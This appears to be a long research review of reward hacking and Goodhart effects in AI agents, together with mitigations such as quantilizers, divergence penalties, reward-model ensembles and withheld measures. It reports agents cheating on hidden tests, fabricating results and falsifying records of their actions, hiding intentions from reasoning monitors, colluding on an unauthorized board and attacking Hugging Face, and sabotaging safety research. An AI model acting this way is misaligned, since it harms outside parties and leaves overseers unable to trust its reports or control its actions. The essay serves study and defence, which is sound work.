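Rates from impossible tasks don't carry over to ordinary work, because an agent can do most ordinary work honestly. In a study by the research group Transluce, which Rogero also cites, nearly 2 per cent of real coding transcripts contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success or weakening the checks on its work.

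### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make an agent's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

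| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's usual method, may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded instead from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

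OpenAI itself reported similar behaviour in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. R&D World quotes the card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, and it means that the amount of detected cheating is also a proxy. Rogero cites earlier OpenAI work which found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested.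 That could mean it noticed less or that it wrote less about what it noticed.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 began communicating on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorized. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

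In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They worked together on a general way to fool the automatic scorer. The attack grew out of this project and seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

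The agents assumed, wrongly, that besides checking their answers, the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each one in the intended way. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some small falsification.

The incident fits the strongest of the three claims, since pursuing a score led to real harm. As in the models of incomplete objectives, the harm was to something the score left out, in this case an outside company's security.

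It is less clear that each agent was trying to maximize its own score. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this question more directly in an experiment that Rogero summarizes. They gave o3 different beliefs about what its users, developers and grader preferred, then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. This is the kind of evidence needed to address Turner's objection, although it comes from one model.

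Rogero also argues that OpenAI's training reinforced the behaviour behind the attack, because agents had been exploiting an internal system for over two months while training continued. This is plausible if the exploits raised the agents' scores. But The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs, so the cause is not yet settled.

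### When exploiting a reward affects other behaviour

Goodhart's law predicts that a model trained on a faulty coding test may produce bad code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that such a model also sabotaged unrelated work, which the law doesn't predict.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic taught models ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through invented documents or through hints in the instructions. Anthropic then trained the models on tasks from its own production systems where those cheats worked. In unrelated tests, models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more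 complex tasks.

The most reliable remedy was to tell the model that it was allowed to cheat. One such instruction, printed in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with permission still cheated on the coding tasks, but they didn't develop the broader misbehaviour. One explanation, which nobody has established, is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns to defy them generally, whereas a model with permission learns only to do as it was told.

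Attempts to reproduce the study have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used four open models, all of which learned to cheat when the instructions included hints, but the worst runs averaged only 4 to 6 per cent misbehaviour across the tests. In a version that used invented documents, one model framed an innocent colleague in 65 per cent of trials of a single scenario, but its overall rate of misbehaviour was about 13 per cent. In a later comment, Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed that rates this low made it hard to say much about the effect of permission.

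Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Learning to cheat made it misbehave more widely, and giving it permission to cheat reduced the misbehaviour to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. They also trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents meant to teach it that cheating was acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after further training it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its stated views were therefore a poor guide to how further training would change it. Permission may have limits, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

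### Corrupted benchmarks and faulty ones

A benchmark can mislead without any Goodhart effect if its tests were faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, had such faults and also showed signs of corruption. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes the audit behind that decision, which covered 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently.

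OpenAI found serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions, in 59.4 per cent of those problems, which is about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If all the flawed problems had been impossible to pass honestly, the highest score possible without cheating would have been 84 per cent, and the best reported scores were already near 80. These flaws existed before anyone optimized for the benchmark, and tests that reject correct solutions understate a model's ability.

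The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorization makes a model look better than it is, especially where the tests are faulty, because a memorized solution can pass a test that rejects other correct answers. This is a Goodhart effect if developers chose training data because it raised the score, since they then corrupted the benchmark by optimizing for it. But the solutions were public, so they could also have entered the training data without anyone aiming for a higher score.

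A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that is less likely to be in the models' training data. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on it, compared with over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, acknowledge that the new tasks were also harder, so memorization doesn't explain the whole gap.

Rogero reports that by June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had used a model to review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8. The model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This is a clearer Goodhart effect, because the agent's own search for a passing answer weakened the link between passing and skill.

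### Whether more capable agents cheat more

Incident reports show that agents behave in these ways, but they can't show how the behaviour changes with capability. Developers control much of what becomes public and rarely publish how many runs had no incidents.

Controlled tests have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor found a similar overall pattern, except in OpenAI's GPT models. But more capable models cheated less on SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks that Rogero cites. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated.

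Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the conflict. If an agent cheats on half of the tasks it can't do honestly, and it can do 60 out of 100, it will cheat on 20. A stronger agent with the same tendency that can do 90 will cheat on only 5. But if developers give the stronger agent harder tasks, and it can do only 60 out of 100, it will again cheat on 20. On another benchmark that Rogero describes, some models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks did cheat on harder versions, which fits this pattern.

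## Weaker optimization as a remedy

Many proxies help under mild optimization and fail only under strong optimization. In Gans's three-reply example, picking the best of four replies improved quality, but picking the best of 100 gave worse results than a random reply. Developers could therefore keep an imperfect proxy and optimize it less, but deciding how much less is difficult because they usually can't observe the goal directly.

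### Accepting anything good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that reaches a set target. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of an agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten.

This agent can still choose an extreme option, because its rule doesn't determine which one it picks when several reach the target. As a commenter pointed out, it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten.

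Designers could instead give the agent no extra credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. It would then reject the gamble, but it would still be a maximizer, with a capped objective. Armstrong expects such an agent to count its paperclips obsessively, since each recount makes it slightly surer that it has nine.

Armstrong worries mainly that a satisficer could reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. In a commenter's example, Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine, so Sally expects only 8.5 if she remains one. A maximizer would refuse nine and take ten, which raises the expected total to nine, so she has a reason to change. She could also plan to refuse the first offer without changing herself, but then she would already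 be acting like a maximizer.

A satisficer may be harmless, but its rule doesn't guarantee that. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research programme that goes further, aiming to design agents without any utility function.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing among the good options. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from them at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

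Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer comes with a guarantee. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up all the actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

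The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is. Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the cost lay in that action. The best rule therefore gives the top-scoring actions as much extra probability as this limit allows.

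In Gans's example, reply C scores highest on the proxy but has the lowest quality, and the base policy produces it 2 per cent of the time. A quantilizer would do as follows:

| Share kept (q) | Chance of reply C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 51% | 4% | 0.880 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.800 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.700 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.400 |

At its best, the quantilizer beats both best-of-n, which peaked at 0.844, and the KL penalty, which peaked at about 0.86. But with q at 5 per cent, it is already worse than the base policy. The guarantee limits how fast the harm can grow, but someone still has to choose q.

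Quantilizers also partly avoid the problem of handing the task to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a maximizer is a good way to reach a target but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would hand the task to a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. This protection weakens if people routinely give tasks to powerful optimizers, because the base distribution then makes that action more likely.

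### When the choices add up

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million choices. With q = 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000 per choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 9.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the base policy.

The result can be much worse if the danger comes from a combination of choices. Suppose an agent approves or refuses 20 requests, and exactly one pattern of answers leads to disaster. A base policy that flips a coin for each request would produce that pattern about one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that handles each request separately always gives whichever answer scores higher on the proxy. If those answers form the dangerous pattern, disaster is certain, even though no single answer became more than twice as likely.

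The quantilizer could instead rank complete patterns of 20 answers and pick from the top half, which would make the chance of disaster at most about two in a million. But ranking whole plans gives up much of the benefit. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices, and the scores of the options for each are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Picking from the top 1 per cent of options for each choice would gain about 2,670 points in total, compared with only about 84 from picking from the top 1 per cent of whole plans.

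### A safe distribution to start from

The guarantee depends on how rare bad outcomes are in the base distribution. In the Transluce study, nearly 2 per cent of real coding transcripts contained severe problems such as weakened checks. At that rate, the bound for q = 0.01 is above 100 per cent, so it rules out nothing. A quantilizer that ranked those transcripts by test scores might well favour the ones with weakened checks.

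The base distribution can also look safe because large harms and large benefits cancel out. Suppose one action in 1,000 has an unforeseen benefit of 1,000 points, and another one in 1,000 does unforeseen harm of the same size. The average effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might keep only the harmful actions and lose 1,000 points every time. The bound on harm still holds, but the quantilizer has excluded the benefits that offset the harm.

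In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) compares the guarantees given by quantilization, imitation and full optimization. He splits the goal into the proxy and a hidden part, and assumes that the human demonstrators don't lose too much on the hidden part on average. If there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be but not to how bad, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. If there is a limit to how bad it can be but not to how good, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a fully general agent faces no limit in either direction, because its actions could have enormous good or bad effects.

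Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy:

- A car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being further to the right. The fully optimized agent stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A simulated robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The optimized agent leaned until it fell over.
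- A pinball player's proxy was the game's score, but the goal also penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimized agent trapped the ball.

Quantilizers beat the optimized agent on all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on the robot task, with q = 0.01. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, so it was a poor predictor of where quantilizing would work best. The trained systems only approximated true quantilizers because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

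How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group. With a language model, a simple substitute is to draw 1,000 replies and pick one of the top ten at random. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small or each sample is a long task.

### Smaller n, KL penalties and early stopping

Best-of-n has a guarantee much like a quantilizer's. It can return a disastrous reply only if at least one of the n draws is disastrous, so the chance of returning one is at most n times the base rate. Lowering n lowers this bound in proportion. Best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but the quantilizer gets a slightly higher proxy score on average. If scores are normally distributed, it averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for best-of-100.

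A KL penalty has no such cap on individual replies, so heavy-tailed errors can make it fail. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, it worked no better than stopping training early. With either method, the developer has to decide how far to optimize, by choosing the strength of the penalty or the length of training.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for developers who know that the goal's direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. Training follows a path that changes direction whenever it reaches a boundary of the feasible region. The rule is to stop when the next segment of the path would point more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, because the score on some goal within θ of the proxy would then start to fall.

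In the earlier two-dimensional example, the goal was y and the proxy was x + y, and their directions were 45 degrees apart. At the wall, the path turns to about 72 degrees from the proxy's direction. The rule allows at most 45 degrees, so training stops at (1, 1), just before the goal falls. With the better proxy, 0.4x + y, the rule allows up to 68 degrees but the path turns to 85, so training stops at the wall again. This time stopping is a mistake, because the goal would have kept rising.

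In tests on small environments, the stopping rule prevented a fall in the true reward every time, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the developer underestimates the angle θ, the outcome can be as bad as without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a more expensive measure of the goal, such as expert judgement. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

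### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* bases a different penalty on its definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal under a base policy, but optimizing the proxy gives worse results than that policy. Requiring a correlation excludes objectives that were never reasonable proxies, such as the exact opposite of the goal. The proxy and the goal can still disagree by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

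The proposed penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, written χ². To calculate it, one divides the probability of each state and action under the optimized policy by its probability under the base policy, averages this ratio over what the optimized policy does, and subtracts 1. If r is the correlation and g is the proxy's gain over the base policy, then the goal's gain is at least

(g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

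with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. A large enough proxy gain therefore guarantees a real one, as long as the policy doesn't move too far.

Gans's example provides a check on this formula. With r = 0.88 and a quantilizer that keeps the top 51 per cent, g is 0.98 and χ² is 0.96. The formula guarantees an improvement in quality of at least 0.09, and the actual improvement is 0.14. If the quantilizer keeps only the top 2 per cent, χ² is 49 and the guarantee disappears, as it should.

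But using the formula requires knowing r. The correlation across replies A and B is exactly 1, so a tester who never saw reply C would conclude that no penalty was necessary.

There are two reasons to prefer this penalty to the usual one. The first is that χ² grows with the probability ratio itself, while KL grows only with its logarithm. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, making enormous errors ten million times as likely produced a KL divergence near zero but a χ² of about 100.

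The usual penalty for moving away from a base policy compares the actions the two policies would take in the same state, so it can miss small differences that add up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states each policy visits would detect this. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. States are harder to compare because their probabilities can't be calculated directly. One way to estimate the ratios of these probabilities is to train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

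The penalties were tested in five environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The gridworld is a small game in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
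| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy optimized without a penalty did worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task, where a KL penalty on states alone did better (−10.24). For the language model, the difference between the two penalties' results was small compared with the variation between training runs. That test used a larger reward model as the goal, which enough optimization could also exploit.

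### How much is safe?

These results come from the penalty strength that gave each method its best true reward. A developer who can't measure the goal couldn't choose the strength that way, though the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess would matter less. Theory offers little further help. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting capability to the right level can be valuable, but they don't show what that level is. The limit set by the amount of data marks where gains run out, which may be well after harm begins.

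Developers can pay people to rate a small sample of outputs during training, and stop training when the ratings fall. This should catch a gradual decline that affects many outputs, but rare but severe failures are much harder to catch. People would need to check about 30,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

### Competition and combined pressure

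Restraint also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In the example with 1,000 choices, an agent that optimized each choice separately would score more than 30 times as high on the proxy as one that ranked whole plans. If customers judge products by that proxy, the careful developer loses business, even if a competitor's higher score comes with a serious risk.

Optimizing less is a smaller disadvantage than it looks when further optimization would no longer improve the goal, because the developer gives up only a higher proxy score. But developers who don't know where that point is have to stop early to be safe, and can lose real gains by doing so. A rule limiting optimization for every developer would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Enforcing it would require a way to compare optimization pressure across different methods, and KL divergence is a poor measure for that.

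Several weak optimizers can also add up to a strong one. Suppose 1,000 companies each use best-of-100 with the same base policy. A customer who takes whichever of their answers has the highest proxy score is effectively using best-of-100,000. If the base disaster rate is one in a million, the upper bound on the probability of disaster rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

A single developer can do the same thing over time by using each optimized model as the base for the next. Three rounds of keeping the top 10 per cent can make an action 1,000 times as likely as at the start. The developer can prevent this by measuring every model against the original base policy. That doesn't work for the 1,000 companies, because each can stay within its own limit while the customer does the final selection.

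## Ensembles, pessimism and withheld measures

A developer who stops optimizing early gives up possible gains because the proxy might be wrong. A proxy that was harder to exploit would allow more optimization. The simplest way to get one is to train several reward models and look for replies that all of them score well.

### Several reward models instead of one

A group of models that score the same reply is called an ensemble. The developer can use the mean of their scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models score three replies to a question:

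| Reply | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Off-topic | 3.0, −0.4, −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Long and evasive | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

If the only candidates are the plain reply and the off-topic one, the mean picks the off-topic reply because its single score of 3.0 outweighs two low ones, while the minimum picks the plain reply. But if the long, evasive reply is also a candidate, it wins under either rule because all three models overrate it. These numbers are invented, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of each kind of error.

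*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. The five models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single model. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement reached about 75 per cent. The gold score never fell when optimization used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized disagreement between its models, but it fell when optimization used the mean score and the labels were noisy.

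In reinforcement learning, those two rules delayed the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced performance.

Random label errors are a fairly easy test for an ensemble because they have no pattern, so different models can make different mistakes in fitting them. The habits of real raters bias every model in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks, and their results were less encouraging.

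Researchers suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would share its errors, so they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different replies out of the same 16 more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the summaries selected by best-of-n with the base policy's. The selected summaries won 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when the ensemble's members had been pretrained separately.

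Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five reward models shared. In one set of human comparisons, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and when the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models agreed about these replies even though the replies were unlike anything in the training data, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

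Ensembles also take a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models. The shared model needs less computation, but it can't provide the diversity that comes from separate pretraining.

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

If J judges make equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

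J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random noise in such a yardstick looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

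They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates flattery by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if flattery deserved the extra point. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer.

In a test on school mathematics problems, five judges chose among 32 answers from a small language model. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 per cent. Using the minimum score or a disagreement penalty gave 10.8 per cent in each case, a difference that could easily be chance. Using all five judges instead of one raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points on average. This was one task with a weak model, so it doesn't overturn Coste and colleagues' preference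 for the more cautious rules.

Ensembles reduce regressional Goodhart because independent noise in the models' scores partly cancels. They help with extremal Goodhart only where the models make different errors on unfamiliar replies. They don't address causal Goodhart, because models that learned from the same data will probably all reward the same correlate of quality, such as length. An adversary who finds an error the models share can exploit it as easily as an error in a single model.

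### Penalizing uncertainty

The minimum and the disagreement penalty are forms of pessimism, which means lowering a reply's score when the reward is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ensemble rules from one formula:

−β log(average of exp(−score/β)).

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. Values in between give roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the plain reply in the table scores 0.70 and the off-topic one 0.08, but the long, evasive one still scores highest, at 1.10.

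*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward when human raters disagree, as well as when models disagree, since both are signs of uncertainty. Neither adjustment helps when the models and the raters confidently make the same mistake.

A developer can also consider coverage, which is how well the base policy's usual replies represent the replies that optimization will favour. Reward models typically learn from the base policy's replies, so they can be very accurate on average and still badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every reply correctly except one worthless reply, which it scores as 1. If the base policy gives that reply once in 10,000 times, the average squared error is only 0.0001. A best-of-100 sample would include the reply about 1 per cent of the time, and a best-of-10,000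 sample about 63 per cent of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. Let ε be the square root of the average squared error, which is 0.01 in the example. For any large n, best-of-n can fall short of a good policy by roughly ε√n, up to the maximum possible loss. A small n avoids this but may miss the good replies. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method reduces it to a multiple of ε. If ε is 0.001 and coverage is good, these losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. These are worst cases, and with independent normal errors a larger n keeps helping.

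Their alternative applies the χ² penalty from *Correlated Proxies* without any training. It draws a batch of replies and scores them. A reply that scores above a cutoff λ gets a weight of (score − λ)/β, and the others get zero, with λ set so that the weights in the batch average 1. The method then draws new replies and accepts one with a probability proportional to its weight. The parameter β controls how cautious the method is. For a fixed β, there is a limit to how much more likely the method can make any reply, however many replies the developer draws.

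In Gans's three-reply example, best-of-100 gives an average quality of 0.466 because it usually returns the overrated reply C. With β = 0.05, the pessimistic method returns C only about 5 per cent of the time, and average quality is 0.88. Drawing more replies doesn't change this. But with β = 0.0005, quality falls to 0.50, so the developer still has to choose β well. The ideal value depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which the developer may not know.

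Huang and colleagues also tested the pessimistic method on school mathematics problems. As n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off. The guarantee sets only a lower bound, so the method's accuracy could still fall towards that bound.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model more conservatively on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own new outputs. This contradicts the usual assumption that a model kept close to its starting point will be safer in later training.

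Pessimism mainly targets extremal Goodhart, but it also helps with regressional Goodhart when some scores are noisier than others. It does little about causal Goodhart if the misleading feature is common in the training data, because the reward model will then have low uncertainty about it. Pessimism can make rare errors less useful to an adversary, but not errors that resemble the training data.

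### Measures that the optimizer doesn't see

Developers can keep a second measure out of training and use it only to check the results. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early example from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of comparisons. They optimized a policy against one and used the other only for measurement. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point.

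A withheld measure is most useful when its errors have a different source from the proxy's. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their trained models with two measures that had played no part in the optimization. One was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking, probably because the larger reward model shared some of the proxies' errors.

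Even an independent measure stays informative only while nothing selects on it, and developers can select on a measure without training on it. Suppose a hidden test shows that a coding agent is cheating. The developers never train on the test, but they change the training method and try again until the agent passes. If one change in 20 stops the cheating and four in 20 only hide it from this test, the agent will pass after four attempts on average, and in 80 per cent of cases it will still be cheating.

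Held-out benchmarks have the same weakness, even if nobody outside sees the questions. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish among 1,024 designs, so by Russo and Zou's bound, using those results to choose a design could inflate its measured score by as much as 3.7 standard deviations of noise. This is about the same limit as for picking the best of 1,000. Most redesign uses the results far less efficiently, but many teams go through more than ten rounds. Testing less often and reporting only coarse results would slow the inflation.

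A model's written reasoning can also serve as a withheld measure. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it withholds the model's reasoning from its automated graders during training. The graders can't directly reward reasoning that merely looks innocent, which was the danger in OpenAI's earlier work on training against a monitor. But if developers repeatedly rejected models whose reasoning looked suspicious, they would still be selecting for reasoning that looks innocent.

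Another option is to rotate the measures, much as Bevan and Hood suggested making hospital inspections less predictable. Suppose inspectors are equally likely to score a clinic on new patients or on follow-ups. The clinic is then in the same position as the AI scheduler that didn't know which group its owner cared about. With diminishing returns, the clinic does best by dividing its hours equally between the two. Rotation therefore works like an ensemble that uses the mean, and it doesn't protect anything the measures all leave out.

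Hidden and rotating measures mainly address adversarial Goodhart, because it is harder to game a test without knowing what is on it. They can also expose causal Goodhart, as when an essay that pupils hadn't prepared for shows that drilling vocabulary didn't improve their writing. A hidden measure can detect extremal failures too, if it is still accurate for unfamiliar outputs. It doesn't remove regressional Goodhart, since choosing the design with the best hidden score still favours designs that scored well by luck.

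### Retraining on the optimizer's outputs

A reward model is often least accurate on the unfamiliar replies that optimization produces, so developers can collect new comparisons of those replies and retrain it. In Gans's example, someone reading ordinary replies could easily miss C, but 87 per cent of the replies from best-of-100 are C, so people comparing them with other replies would soon discover that the reward model overrated C. A real model overrates many replies, and correcting one error may make another overrated reply the top scorer.

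Retraining could also make better use of a limited number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues place a limit on the gain from a given amount of data, assuming that developers choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about the replies' quality. They leave to future work the case where developers choose comparisons as they learn.

The new labels have to be better than the reward model's own guesses. Reddy M and Karmakar got such labels by running the programs when they retrained their learned checker. People, however, may not notice the errors that a system has learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

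Retraining addresses extremal Goodhart by extending the data into the range that optimization has reached. It can also correct a causal error, such as rewarding length, because raters will see long replies that are no better than short ones. It does less for regressional Goodhart, since the new labels also contain noise. An agent could also defeat retraining by behaving well only while people are collecting comparisons.

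Updating the reward model also changes the proxy, so a score of 5 from this month's model may not mean the same as a 5 from last month's. To find out whether the latest round improved anything, developers need a measure kept out of the training loop. That measure becomes less useful each time they use its results to decide what to do next.
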